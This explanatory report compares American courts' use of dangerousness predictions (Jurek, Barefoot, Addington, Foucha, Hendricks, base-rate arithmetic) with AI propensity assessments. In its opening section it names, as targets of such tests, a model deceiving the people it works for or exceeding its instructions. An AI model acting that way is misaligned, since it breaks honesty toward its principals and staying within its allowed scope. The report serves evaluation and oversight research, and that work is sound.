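# What courts' experience with predicting human dangerousness implies for AI propensity assessment

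## What is a dangerousness prediction, and why compare it with an AI propensity assessment?

A dangerousness prediction is a judgment that a person is likely to commit serious violence. American judges, juries and parole boards have relied on such judgments for decades to decide whom to confine, whom to release and, in Texas and several other states, whom to sentence to death. Lawyers in capital cases call this "future dangerousness". The prediction may come from a psychiatrist who has interviewed the person, from a points table that researchers built from the records of earlier offenders, or from the decision-maker's sense of the case.

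Researchers now make similar judgments about AI models. An AI propensity assessment, also called a disposition assessment, is a test or audit of what a model tends to do, such as deceive the people it works for or exceed its instructions. Courts have long attached legal consequences to predictions about people, and a legislature that wanted to do the same with AI assessments could study their record.

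### What the law asks

Legal writers used the word "propensity" well before anyone applied it to software. Shah's 1978 book chapter, *Dangerousness and Mental Illness*, defined dangerousness as a propensity to engage in dangerous behaviour, by which he meant a higher likelihood than other people have. He defined dangerous behaviour as force, or the open threat of it, of a kind likely to injure someone else. Miller and Morris (1987), in *Predictions of Dangerousness*, measured dangerousness by multiplying the type and size of the harm by the level of risk. They also limited the term to intentional violence against other people. Fear of violent crime drives the demand for prediction, even though traffic and industrial accidents injure far more people than criminals do.

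A usable prediction needs a time period and a set of conditions as well as a harm and its likelihood. A 10% chance of violence over a weekend is much more alarming than the same chance spread over thirty years. The chance may also differ depending on whether the person is living alone and drinking or living in a halfway house with a job. Slobogin, in *Principles of Risk Assessment*, a 2018 paper on sentencing and policing, argues that a prediction should fit the exact legal question in all these respects, and finds that existing instruments often don't. The research behind one widely used instrument counted a simple assault as violence and covered seven years, although many sentences are much shorter. Few instruments help a judge work out whether an ankle bracelet or outpatient treatment would prevent the harm as well as prison would.

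Shah had reached the same conclusion about conditions through psychology. He described a "conceptual shortcut" in which an observer calls something a person did dangerous, then attributes a trait of dangerousness to the person, and finally calls the person dangerous. By the last step, the observer is no longer considering the setting. The evidence Shah reviewed favoured explaining behaviour by the interaction between person and situation rather than by either one alone. In one study of patients leaving mental hospitals, predicting accurately how they would manage depended on knowing about the jobs, family and support waiting for them, rather than on anything researchers had measured about the patients themselves.

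Shah counted fifteen kinds of legal decision that depend on dangerousness, including prison furloughs and the transfer of juveniles to adult courts. Five of them matter most here.

- At bail, under the U.S. Code's *Release or detention of a defendant pending trial*, a federal judge must order detention if no conditions of release would reasonably assure the defendant's return to court and the safety of "any other person and the community".
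- At sentencing, a judge may imprison or treat an offender who seems likely to offend again and keep a low-risk one out of prison, the two aims to which *Risk Assessment in Criminal Sentencing* (2016) traces the recent interest in formal risk scores.
- At parole, a board releases the prisoners it thinks less likely to commit a crime during the parole period and may hold the others.
- In civil commitment, which is confinement in a hospital outside the criminal law, the U.S. Code's *Hospitalization of a person due for release* reaches prisoners near the end of a sentence whose mental disease or defect would make their release a "substantial risk of bodily injury to another person" or of serious damage to property.
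- In a death penalty case, under the Texas Code of Criminal Procedure's *Procedure in Capital Case*, jurors decide "whether there is a probability that the defendant would commit criminal acts of violence" amounting to a continuing threat to society, a question on which the Supreme Court let psychiatrists testify in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983).

None of the quoted phrases specifies a number or a time period. The Texas wording is the oddest, because the prosecution must prove a probability beyond reasonable doubt. Slobogin reads this as technically requiring proof of a 51% likelihood of further violence, which is much easier to prove to that standard than that the violence will happen.

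### How experts make the prediction

Clinical prediction is an expert's unaided judgment, usually made after an interview or a review of the file. The expert draws on training, experience and observation of the person, without a written rule for getting from these to a conclusion. Miller and Morris object that this leaves a court almost nothing to examine except the expert's reputation, experience and record of right and wrong predictions.

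An actuarial tool removes the expert's discretion from the last step by combining fixed factors into a score under a fixed rule. Researchers link each score to the reoffending rate they observed among earlier people who received it. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), the seven-year instrument that Slobogin criticises, has twelve factors, including age, marital status, misconduct at elementary school and a history of alcohol abuse. The evaluator uses a table to assign points for each factor, then adds them. The total places the person in one of nine bands, with rates of violent offending within seven years that range from 0% to 100%.

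Structured professional judgment falls between these methods. The expert rates a fixed list of risk factors, then reaches an overall judgment without a formula. In the HCR-20, a common instrument, ten of the twenty factors concern the person's history, five concern present clinical symptoms and five concern future circumstances, such as stress or a lack of personal support. The expert rates each factor 0, 1 or 2. An evaluator could add the ratings into a score out of 40, but its developers advise against judging risk strictly by arithmetic and prefer a verdict of high, medium or low risk.

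### Why rare harms produce so many false alarms

The same arithmetic limits all three methods. The base rate is the share of a population that shows the predicted behaviour in a stated period. A false positive is a person (or, later in this report, a model) wrongly judged dangerous, and a false negative is one wrongly judged safe. The positive predictive value is the share of those judged dangerous who go on to cause the predicted harm. It is probably the most important of these numbers for someone about to lose their liberty.

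Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people will be violent, a base rate of 10%. A test flags 75% of the violent people and clears 75% of the rest. It therefore flags 75 people who will be violent and 225 who won't. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who will be violent, is 75 out of 300, or 25%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of violent people whom the test flags and *f* the share of harmless people whom it flags,

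$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Holding the test constant and changing only the population gives the following results for 10,000 people.

| Base rate | People who will be violent | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 75% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 750 | 2,250 | 25% |
| 1% | 100 | 75 | 2,475 | about 3% |

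When a harm is rare, even a fairly accurate test will be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Catching more of the violent people hardly helps, because the wrong flags all come from the harmless majority. At a base rate of 1%, a version of the test that missed no violent people would still be right about only 4% of the people it flagged. For the original test to be right about half the people it flags at that base rate, it would have to clear more than 99% of harmless people instead of 75%.

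Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, points out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Such a model is useless because it identifies none of the people who will reoffend.

People, including experts, are bad at keeping the base rate in mind. Shah cites experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people use the base rate sensibly when they know nothing else about a case, but ignore it once they have a specific detail, even a worthless one. The correct procedure is to start from the base rate and adjust it only as far as the evidence justifies. In Shah's made-up example, 10% of a group of patients are likely to be violent, and a certain profile (young, male, with arrests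 and a drink or drug problem) fits 40% of the violent patients and 8% of the others. Because the profile is five times as common among the violent patients, fitting it raises the odds of violence from 1:9 to 5:9, or from 10% to about 36%. A patient who fits the profile will still probably not be violent.

Figures from real courts can be lower than those in the invented examples. *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson's 2018 article on bail reform, reports that defendants flagged as high risk for violence by the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail instrument, have about an 8% chance of rearrest on a violent charge within six months. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of violence because the police never learn of some violent acts, but a great deal of violence would have to go undetected for most of the flagged defendants to have been violent in that time.

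Such a flag still carries information. In the 1% row of the table, the people flagged are almost nine times as likely to be violent as the people cleared. Miller and Morris assumed that the best long-term predictions of their day were right once for every two false alarms, which they considered a very high rate given how rare serious violence is. They called three people, one of whom will soon commit a grave assault, "a very dangerous group indeed". Predictions are also right more often when they are limited to groups in which the harm is common. Shah mentions a study in which 40% of 45 men with two previous convictions for violence were later convicted of violence again.

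Statistics can't settle how high a risk must be to justify locking someone up. Anyone who designs a scoring tool has to choose a cut-off above which a person counts as high risk, and lowering it produces more false positives but fewer false negatives. Mayson imagines a state that screens visitors to its motor vehicle office and detains everyone with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would presumably object, but 16% is the six-month rearrest rate of the defendants whom Florida's bail instrument classes as high risk. Anyone who would detain those defendants but not the visitors needs to explain why defendants are different, and Mayson argues that no clear explanation exists.

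Two further measures don't require choosing a cut-off. One is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Slobogin gives 0.75 as typical for the VRAG. This doesn't mean that a high scorer has a 75% chance of being violent. The test in the table has an AUC of 0.75 in every row (counting ties as half), while its positive predictive value falls from 75% to 3%. Slobogin proposes that courts require an AUC of about 0.75 before they use a tool to adjust confinement, by analogy with "clear and convincing" proof, which lawyers conventionally put at 75% certainty. He also requires a sufficient probability of offending, which is necessary because the AUC doesn't give that probability.

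A tool is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the people it assigns a 10% risk reoffend. A perfectly calibrated tool can still give a court very little information, for instance if it assigns everybody the base rate. A tool can also be well calibrated when most of the people in its top band turn out to be harmless, provided that the stated risk for that band is low. The mistake then occurs when an official turns "8%" into "high risk" and somebody else takes that to mean "will be violent". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

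### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capabilities are what it can do when it tries, while its propensities are what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system can work out the most productive allocation, and does so when age and gender aren't involved. But if it has a propensity to give certain responsibilities to men, its allocations will be unfair and often inefficient, and a test of its planning ability would not reveal why. Dangerousness predictions have always been about propensity in this sense, because almost any adult can injure someone and the court wants to know who will.

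Dangerousness prediction and AI propensity assessment are worth comparing because both use a limited record to infer future conduct, in circumstances that may not resemble those in which the record was made. A psychiatrist or a parole board infers what a person will do from an interview, a file and a list of convictions. An evaluator infers what a model will do from its answers to a set of prompts, usually written to bring out the tendency in question. Either inference may justify restraint before any harm has occurred. A person may be held in a cell or a hospital ward, and a model may have its release blocked or its permissions narrowed. The comparison is an inference, since Shah, Slobogin and Mayson write about people, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues write about models. However, both Shah and the AI researchers cite the same 1968 work by the psychologist Walter Mischel, and Shah uses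 Mischel's later work to argue that prediction must take account of the situation as well as the person.

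## Why did the Supreme Court admit predictions of dangerousness in death penalty cases?

In 1976 the Supreme Court let Texas make a death sentence depend on a prediction of whether a murderer would be violent again, and in 1983 it refused to bar psychiatrists from giving jurors their predictions. The majority in 1983 reasoned that jurors had to make the prediction anyway, and that a defendant's lawyers could expose an expert who got it wrong. It never found that psychiatrists were good at predicting violence.

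### The question Texas put to its jurors

Texas wrote its question about dangerousness after the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the state's earlier death penalty procedure in 1972. The new law limited capital murder to five situations, such as killing a police officer or killing for pay, and required a second hearing before the same jury to decide the sentence. *Jurek v. Texas* (1976) reproduces the three questions for that hearing, called special issues. Jurors decided whether the defendant had killed deliberately and with a reasonable expectation that someone would die. If the evidence raised the point, they decided whether he had responded unreasonably to provocation by the victim. They also decided whether there was a "probability" that he would commit violent crimes amounting to "a continuing threat to society".

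The prosecution had to prove its case on each question beyond a reasonable doubt. If all twelve jurors answered yes to every question, the judge had to impose a death sentence. If ten answered no to any question, the sentence was life imprisonment.

In practice, the prediction alone often decided the case. A capital murder conviction already required an intentional or knowing killing, so Justice Harry Blackmun thought every convicted defendant would also meet the deliberateness test. Provocation came up only in some cases.

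The statute left much of this important question undefined. As Section 1 mentioned, it gives no number or time period. In *Jurek*, three justices also acknowledged that the highest Texas criminal court had "yet to define precisely" what counted as criminal acts of violence or a continuing threat to society. One juror might have been thinking of another murder, while a different juror was thinking of a fist fight in a prison yard. The statute also didn't specify whether "society" included prison, where a murderer spared the death penalty would live. Prosecution experts dealt with that gap by testifying that the defendant would be dangerous in either place.

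### Difficult but not impossible

Jerry Jurek was 22 when he killed a ten-year-old girl, Wendy Adams. No psychiatrist testified at his sentencing hearing. Several witnesses described his bad reputation, and his father responded that Jurek had worked steadily since leaving school and helped support the family. The jurors concluded from this testimony that Jurek would probably be violent again.

Jurek's lawyers argued that nobody can predict human behaviour and that the question put to the jury was too vague. Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens answered that prediction is difficult but possible. They called the Texas jury's task "basically no different" from the predictions that judges make when they set bail and choose sentences, and that parole boards also make. Justice Byron White, joined by two others, thought the Texas questions had a "common-sense core of meaning" that jurors could understand.

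The comparison with bail and parole shows that the legal system relies on predictions, but not that they are accurate. The footnotes supporting the comparison in *Jurek* cite model rules for bail, sentencing and parole, but no study of how often such predictions come true. A bail decision also lasts for months, and a judge can revise it.

Jurors also had to use the dangerousness question to consider reasons for sparing a defendant's life, which helps explain why the justices wanted so much evidence let in. The Court held on the same day that a jury must be free to consider such reasons, but the Texas statute didn't mention them. The three justices approved the statute because the Texas court had promised to let jurors consider age, duress and mental pressure when they judged future danger. This was awkward because a severe mental disturbance can make someone less blameworthy and also more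 likely to be violent again. The justices thought it essential that the jury have "all possible relevant information". Dix (1977), in *Administration of the Texas Death Penalty Statutes*, soon questioned whether a procedure built on predicting dangerousness was constitutional even after this ruling.

### The ninety-minute examination

The Texas system already included psychiatric testimony when the Supreme Court approved it. By then the Texas court had upheld only one other death sentence under the new law, Ernest Smith's. It had relied partly on the conclusion of James Grigson, a psychiatrist later nicknamed "Dr. Death", that Smith was a sociopath whose conduct wouldn't change.

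Smith had taken part in an armed robbery of a grocery store in which his accomplice shot a clerk dead. His only previous conviction was for possessing marijuana. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Estelle v. Smith* (1981), the trial judge asked for a psychiatric examination to find out whether Smith was fit to stand trial, although his lawyers hadn't raised the issue. Grigson spoke to him in jail for about 90 minutes and reported that he was fit.

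After the conviction, the prosecution called Grigson as its only witness on the sentence. His name wasn't on the witness list that the defence had obtained. He told the jury that Smith was "a very severe sociopath", that his condition would only get worse, that no treatment could change it and that he would commit similar crimes if he had the chance. Grigson based these conclusions largely on how Smith described the robbery, particularly what he took to be a lack of remorse.

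The Supreme Court set the death sentence aside because of how Grigson had obtained his evidence. Nobody had warned Smith that he could stay silent or that his answers might be used to sentence him to death, which violated the Fifth Amendment's protection against compelled self-incrimination. The examination also violated his Sixth Amendment right to counsel, because nobody had told his lawyers that it would cover future dangerousness. After this ruling, a state couldn't compel a defendant to answer a psychiatrist's questions and then use the answers at a capital sentencing hearing, unless he had asked for a psychiatric evaluation or offered psychiatric evidence himself.

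The blog post *Dr. Death, This Side of the Twilight Zone* quotes an earlier opinion on the case, in which Judge Wendell Odom of the Texas court wrote that he found no testimony qualifying Grigson "as an expert in predicting the future". The Supreme Court didn't consider whether Grigson could make such predictions, and added that it was not disapproving of psychiatric testimony about dangerousness. The ruling may even have made careful work less attractive to prosecutors, because a psychiatrist who examined the defendant now had to respect his rights to silence and to counsel, requirements that didn't affect a psychiatrist who never met him.

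### A prediction about a man neither doctor had met

In November 1978, a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. He had four previous convictions for drug offences and unlawful possession of firearms, none involving violence. He had also broken out of a New Mexico jail while facing charges of statutory rape and of unlawfully restraining a child. Character witnesses from five states testified that he had a bad reputation, without describing anything he had done.

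The facts of the sentencing hearing come mostly from Blackmun's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). Testimony from two psychiatrists, Grigson and John Holbrook, took up more than half of the hearing. Neither had examined Barefoot or asked to. Instead, the prosecutor read each of them a long hypothetical question describing a man with Barefoot's record, reputation and crime, and asked for an opinion about that man.

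Holbrook diagnosed Barefoot as a "criminal sociopath" and said "within reasonable psychiatric certainty" that he would probably be violent again. Grigson rated him "above ten" on a sociopathy scale of one to ten and put the chance of future violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". Both said that prison would not change the risk.

Barefoot's lawyer cross-examined Holbrook and Grigson about research showing that such predictions are unreliable. Holbrook knew many of the studies and disagreed with them. Grigson hadn't heard of most of them, and told the jury that only a small minority of psychiatrists accepted the studies' conclusions and that the American Psychiatric Association (APA) did not. The defence called no expert. The jury answered yes to both questions after an hour.

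When the case reached the Supreme Court, the APA filed a brief supporting Barefoot. It told the justices that the unreliability of long-term predictions of violence was "an established fact within the profession", and that, by its best estimate, two out of three such predictions were wrong. The APA also considered it unethical for psychiatrists to give a professional opinion about someone they hadn't examined. Grigson had therefore misinformed the jury about his profession's view, and nobody at the trial had corrected him.

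### Justice White's argument and the replies to it

White wrote for five justices, and a sixth, Stevens, agreed that the sentence should stand. White said that asking the U.S. Supreme Court to exclude all psychiatric testimony on dangerousness was like asking it "to disinvent the wheel". *Jurek* had settled that a state could make future danger a ground for execution, and that ordinary jurors could judge it. If jurors could do so, White reasoned, it would be odd to hold that psychiatrists knew too little to give an opinion.

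This argument works only if psychiatrists know at least as much as jurors do and jurors give psychiatrists' opinions no more weight than they deserve. The APA denied that psychiatrists had any special skill at long-term prediction, and Blackmun added that a layman with the right statistics would do at least as well. He accepted *Jurek* but read it as approving the question put to jurors, not every kind of evidence a prosecutor might offer on it. A doctor who calls the defendant a menace "within reasonable psychiatric certainty" appears to be reporting a medical finding, while a neighbour who says the same is plainly giving an opinion. Grigson had told *Texas Monthly* in 1978 that "any man off the street" would reach his conclusions, but that jurors "feel a little better" hearing them from a psychiatrist. If he was right, his testimony made jurors more confident in their verdict without adding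 to what they knew, and White's first step fails.

White next argued that if psychiatric predictions were too unreliable for a sentencing hearing, courts would have to reconsider them elsewhere, especially in civil commitment, where they depend heavily on psychiatrists to decide who is dangerous. He was right that the question would spread, but unwelcome consequences are not evidence that the predictions are accurate. Blackmun also thought civil commitment differed from sentencing. Emergency commitment calls for short-term predictions, which he described as considerably more accurate, and a hospital can monitor a patient and release him when the doctors change their minds. The APA had called monitoring and a willingness to change one's mind the only acceptable practice in such assessments, and an execution rules out both.

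The strongest part of White's opinion distinguishes admissibility, whether a jury may hear evidence, from weight, how much that evidence should count. American courts generally admit relevant evidence and let the jury decide its weight. Blackmun replied that there is a standard exception for expert opinion that existing knowledge can't support. He noted that courts almost always excluded lie detector results, even though a skilled examiner was right about 80 to 90 percent of the time by a conservative estimate.

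But the exclusions Blackmun cited came from ordinary evidence law, while White was deciding whether the Constitution barred states from admitting the testimony. States could still exclude it, as California's highest court had in 1981 when it ruled that admitting a psychiatrist's prediction at a capital sentencing hearing was an error under state law. To show that bad evidence made a death sentence unconstitutional, Blackmun needed the Court's earlier statements that a death sentence demands more reliability than a prison term. White didn't address those statements, except to say that he saw "no constitutional barrier" to using the ordinary rules in a capital case.

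Leaving the weight of the evidence to the jury is fair only if jurors can judge it, and White relied on the adversary process to help them do so. The defence can cross-examine the psychiatrist and call others who disagree. He even thought that extreme claims were easier to attack. At a later hearing in federal court, a psychiatrist called by Barefoot's lawyers testified that a doctor who claimed to be 100% sure without an examination would be thrown off the hospital's staff "for his arrogance". White remarked that the defence could have offered the jury similar testimony but hadn't. Texas law provided up to $500 for investigation and expert testimony to defendants who couldn't afford them, and Barefoot didn't claim that the trial court had refused him an expert.

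The trial gives little support to White's confidence. The only safeguard used was cross-examination, and Grigson responded to it by misstating his profession's opinion. Blackmun doubted that a defence expert would have helped much either. An honest expert can say only that nobody knows whether the defendant will be violent, and jurors who must answer that question will be drawn to a witness who offers an answer. He cited a study of civil commitment in which judges, who hear such witnesses regularly, followed psychiatrists' predictions in 86.7% of cases. Some of those predictions may have been sound, so the figure doesn't prove that the judges deferred too much, but it gives little sign that they examined the predictions closely.

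In another study in the dissent, the only factor statistically linked to whether psychiatrists predicted violence was the crime the person was charged with. Yet the psychiatrists mentioned the charge as a reason in only a third of cases, and most often cited "delusional or impaired thinking". Cross-examination may not be able to solve this problem, because a lawyer can attack a stated reason much more easily than one the expert doesn't mention and perhaps hasn't noticed.

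In his most quoted remark, White wrote that neither Barefoot nor the APA claimed that psychiatrists were always wrong about future dangerousness, "only most of the time". Blackmun replied that this missed the point completely. He thought a prediction that is wrong two times out of three had almost no value as evidence, and he quoted a law review article that rated such judgments below a coin flip.

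The coin is a misleading comparison. If 10% of a group will be violent, someone who flags people by tossing a coin will be right about 10% of those he flags, so an expert who is right about a third of the people he flags does more than three times as well. If a third of the group will be violent, the same expert does no better than the coin. The error rate alone doesn't determine what a prediction is worth, and White was entitled to say that evidence can be useful even when it is usually wrong.

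That concession doesn't justify admitting the testimony in this case. If "a probability" means more likely than not, a method that is right one time in three can't prove it, least of all beyond a reasonable doubt. If it means any appreciable chance, nearly every murderer qualifies, so the question hardly distinguishes among them. The psychiatrists also didn't present their predictions as one-in-three chances, and Grigson claimed to be certain.

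The estimate came from research on people in institutions who had mental illnesses and a history of violence, so it didn't clearly apply to people like Barefoot either. The lower court had defended the testimony by finding that predictions become much more accurate when a person has repeatedly been violent, and White quoted this with approval. Blackmun agreed about the general pattern but pointed out that Barefoot didn't fit it, because the prosecution had shown no violence by him apart from the murder.

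Barefoot also objected that a psychiatrist should at least meet the person whose future he is predicting. White replied, quoting an 1879 decision, that doctors had long testified about patients they hadn't seen, and that the lack of an examination again affected only the weight of the evidence. The defence could have put its own version of the facts to the witnesses, who admitted that different facts might change their opinions. This reasoning is sound as ordinary evidence law, but a hypothetical question gives the psychiatrist only what the jury has already heard. All he can add is skill in interpreting it, which the APA said psychiatrists lacked.

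White conceded that the testimony had made a death sentence more likely, but held that this didn't make it inadmissible. Texas executed Barefoot in October 1984. The following year, *Ake v. Oklahoma* partly repaired the safeguard White had relied on, by requiring states to give poor defendants access to a psychiatrist when the prosecution uses psychiatric evidence of dangerousness at a capital sentencing hearing. The *Barefoot* decision remained in force even after *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* set stricter rules for scientific evidence in 1993. *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (Perlin, 2024) calls *Barefoot* the Court's "most roundly-criticized criminal procedure decision in modern history".

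### When the expert counted race

In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the harmful prediction came from the defendant's own witness. Duane Buck had killed his former girlfriend and a man who was with her in Houston in 1995. At his sentencing hearing, his lawyers called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, who thought Buck was unlikely to be violent in prison, although they knew Quijano's report listed Buck's race as a factor that increased the probability of future violence. Quijano said this in his testimony, and the prosecutor had him confirm it on cross-examination. The jury sentenced Buck to death.

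The Court held, by six votes to two, that Buck's lawyers had failed him so badly that they violated the Sixth Amendment. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that no competent defence lawyer would introduce such evidence about his own client. Texas argued that the references to race were too brief to have mattered. Roberts disagreed, partly because they came from a qualified expert appointed by the trial judge, and jurors might well have valued his opinion on the main issue. Blackmun had made much the same point about expert authority in 1983.

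The ruling did not overturn *Barefoot*, because it concerned the lawyers' conduct and the use of race. It does show that a court can object to a prediction for reasons other than accuracy. Quijano based his view on the over-representation of Black people among violent offenders. Roberts objected that the law punishes people for what they do and not for who they are, and that objection would have applied even if the pattern had improved Quijano's forecasts. Buck later pleaded guilty in an agreement that gave him a life sentence.

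### Where jurors still predict

Texas still asks capital juries about a defendant's future dangerousness, but in 1991 the legislature dropped the questions about deliberateness and provocation and added one about whether mitigating circumstances justify a life sentence. Jurors therefore no longer have to treat a defendant's youth or illness purely as evidence about his future. Since 2005 the alternative to death has been life without parole, so the "society" that a defendant spared execution might threaten is in most cases a prison.

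Oregon adopted the Texas question and removed it in 2019. Virginia also allowed death sentences based on future dangerousness, until it abolished capital punishment in 2021. Oklahoma, Idaho and Wyoming have made continuing danger one of several aggravating circumstances, findings that can make a murderer eligible for the death penalty. Idaho's version refers to a "propensity to commit murder". Jurors in those three states can reach a death sentence on other grounds, whereas a Texas jury has to find that the defendant will probably be violent again.

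## What must a state prove before it confines someone as dangerous?

Since the 1970s, the U.S. Supreme Court has required states to prove that a person is dangerous and has a mental illness, or something close to one, before holding them in a psychiatric hospital. The evidence must be clear and convincing, and the state must release the person once either condition ends. A psychiatrist who testifies at a commitment hearing may predict no better than the two who testified against Thomas Barefoot, but the prediction is one requirement among several, and doctors can revise it later.

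### Danger plus a disorder

A Florida judge sent Kenneth Donaldson to a state hospital in January 1957, after his father reported that he had delusions. Donaldson stayed for nearly 15 years. The superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, later admitted that he knew of no dangerous act Donaldson had committed. Donaldson had earned his own living for about 14 years before his commitment. A halfway house offered to take him in, and an old college friend offered four times, but O'Connor refused every offer.

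In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a state can't confine "without more" a nondangerous person who can live safely outside, alone or with help. Mental illness by itself doesn't justify simple custody. The Court left open, through the words "without more", whether a state may hold a harmless person in order to treat him, since the hospital had barely treated Donaldson. Staff conceded in court that his "milieu therapy" was a euphemism for keeping him in the hospital.

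Louisiana later did the reverse and held a man it considered dangerous without claiming that he was ill. In 1984, a court found Terry Foucha not guilty of burglary and a firearms offence because he had been insane at the time. Four years later, a doctor testified that Foucha had recovered from what was probably a drug-induced psychosis and was in "good shape" mentally. But Foucha had an antisocial personality, which the doctor didn't consider a mental disease, and had been in several altercations at the hospital. The doctor would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that he was safe. Because Louisiana law required Foucha to prove that he wasn't dangerous, this testimony was enough for the court to send him back to the hospital.

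The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this arrangement by five votes to four in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). A state could keep someone like Foucha only while he was both mentally ill and dangerous. Justice White, who had also written *Barefoot*, wrote the opinion. He still considered psychiatric opinion reliable enough for both commitment and release, as he told the dissenters, but he objected to confinement on a prediction alone. He pointed out that nobody had cited any authority for holding a convicted criminal indefinitely, beyond his sentence, because he would probably commit other crimes.

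Kansas found a way to do something close to that through its Sexually Violent Predator Act, which allowed the state to commit sex offenders at the end of their prison terms if a "mental abnormality or personality disorder" made them likely to offend again. Leroy Hendricks, who had molested children for decades, told the jury that he couldn't control the urge when he was under stress. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his commitment in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), again by five votes to four. When the Court restated the test five years later, it required proper procedures and standards of evidence, a finding of danger, and "some additional factor" such as a mental abnormality. That factor doesn't have to be an illness psychiatrists would recognise, because legislators defined the term "mental abnormality".

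Requiring a personality disorder doesn't narrow the group much either, since antisocial personality disorder alone fits 40% to 60% of male prisoners, by an estimate the U.S. Supreme Court cited. Michael Crane had that diagnosis, along with exhibitionism. He had exposed himself to two women, assaulted one of them and threatened to rape her. Kansas argued that it didn't have to prove any loss of self-control, while Crane argued that it had to prove a complete loss. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Kansas v. Crane* describes the outcome as an "intermediate position". The Court's seven-justice majority in *Kansas v. Crane* (2002) required proof of serious difficulty in controlling behaviour, enough to distinguish the person from a "dangerous but typical recidivist".

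Justice Antonin Scalia asked in dissent how a judge could explain to jurors how much difficulty in controlling himself they had to find. Jurors may also count the same facts twice, once for the disorder and once for the prediction, because the main evidence that a man can't control himself is usually the list of crimes that makes him look dangerous.

Pretrial detention is the main case in which the government can confine someone as dangerous without proving a mental disorder. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), six justices upheld the detention rule in the federal bail law, which had other limits instead. The government had to show probable cause for a serious charge and clear and convincing evidence of "an identified and articulable threat to an individual or the community". The defendant had a lawyer, a hearing, written reasons and a quick appeal, and speedy trial law limited how long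 detention could last. The majority addressed accuracy only by repeating an earlier remark that there is "nothing inherently unattainable" about predicting crime, which is close to what the justices had said in *Jurek*. In *Foucha*, White distinguished *Salerno* because Congress, unlike Louisiana, had limited detention carefully.

### How sure the court must be

In December 1975, Texas police arrested Frank Addington for threatening his mother. He had been in and out of the state's hospitals since 1969 and didn't dispute that he was mentally ill. Two psychiatrists testified that he was "probably dangerous". Addington argued that they had no substantial basis for that conclusion, and that a jury should have to find him dangerous beyond a reasonable doubt before the state could confine him.

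In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, the plaintiff needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, so the parties share the risk about equally. In a criminal trial, society takes nearly all of the risk. Burger thought that a person facing commitment shouldn't have to share the risk equally, because a wrongful commitment hurts him much more than a wrongful release hurts the state. He also worried that a jury using the preponderance standard might commit someone for a few isolated instances of odd behaviour.

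A simple formula expresses the same idea. If a wrongful commitment is *k* times as bad as a wrongful release, a court that wants to keep the total harm from its mistakes as low as possible should commit only when its confidence in the case exceeds

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

When the two mistakes are equally bad, this gives a threshold of 50%. The conventional 75% for clear and convincing evidence implies that a wrongful commitment is three times as bad as a wrongful release, and 95%, a common figure for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, implies that it is nineteen times as bad. Burger gave no numbers, and admitted that no study had compared how juries apply the three standards.

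Burger nevertheless chose the middle standard. He argued that commitment isn't punishment, that a sick person wrongly freed without treatment doesn't clearly benefit, and that doctors, relatives and friends would have continuing chances to correct a wrongful commitment. A criminal jury decides whether the accused did a particular thing, while a commitment jury has to rely on experts to interpret the facts. "Given the lack of certainty and the fallibility of psychiatric diagnosis", Burger doubted that a state could ever prove illness and likely danger beyond a reasonable doubt. Requiring it to do so might keep many patients from treatment they badly needed.

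This last reason is the weakest. Doubt about the evidence normally counts against the side that has to prove its case, but here the Court used it to make proof easier. The law review article *Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and legislatures. There is also evidence in *Addington* that the criminal standard was workable. A footnote lists eight states that had adopted it by statute for commitment, and courts in several other places had too.

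Texas's own position was even odder. Its highest civil court had rejected the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, for commitment largely because it questioned whether the state could prove future danger to that standard. Yet Texas had required capital juries to find future danger beyond a reasonable doubt since 1973. Burger, who wrote *Addington*, joined the majority in *Barefoot* four years later.

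### How likely the harm must be

Part of the explanation is that two thresholds are involved: how likely the harm must be, and how sure the court must be that it is that likely. John Monahan and David Wexler distinguished them in a 1978 article, *A Definite Maybe*, which Burger cited on a different point. A state could, for instance, prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a person has a 30% chance of being violent.

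Suppose researchers followed 1,000 released men with the same relevant history as the man in court, and 300 of them committed a violent crime within ten years. The margin of error on that 30% is about three percentage points. If the man in court is typical of the group, which is a large assumption, a judge can be nearly certain that his risk is between 25% and 50%. The judge could then commit him under a statute that requires clear and convincing proof of a "substantial risk", but would have to let him go if the statute required the same level of proof that he will more likely than not be violent.

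Suppose the researchers had found only ten such men, six of whom were violent. The best estimate of the risk would double to 60%, but there would be little evidence for it. A judge who began with no opinion about the rate should be about 73% sure that it exceeds half. That satisfies the ordinary civil standard but falls just short of 75%.

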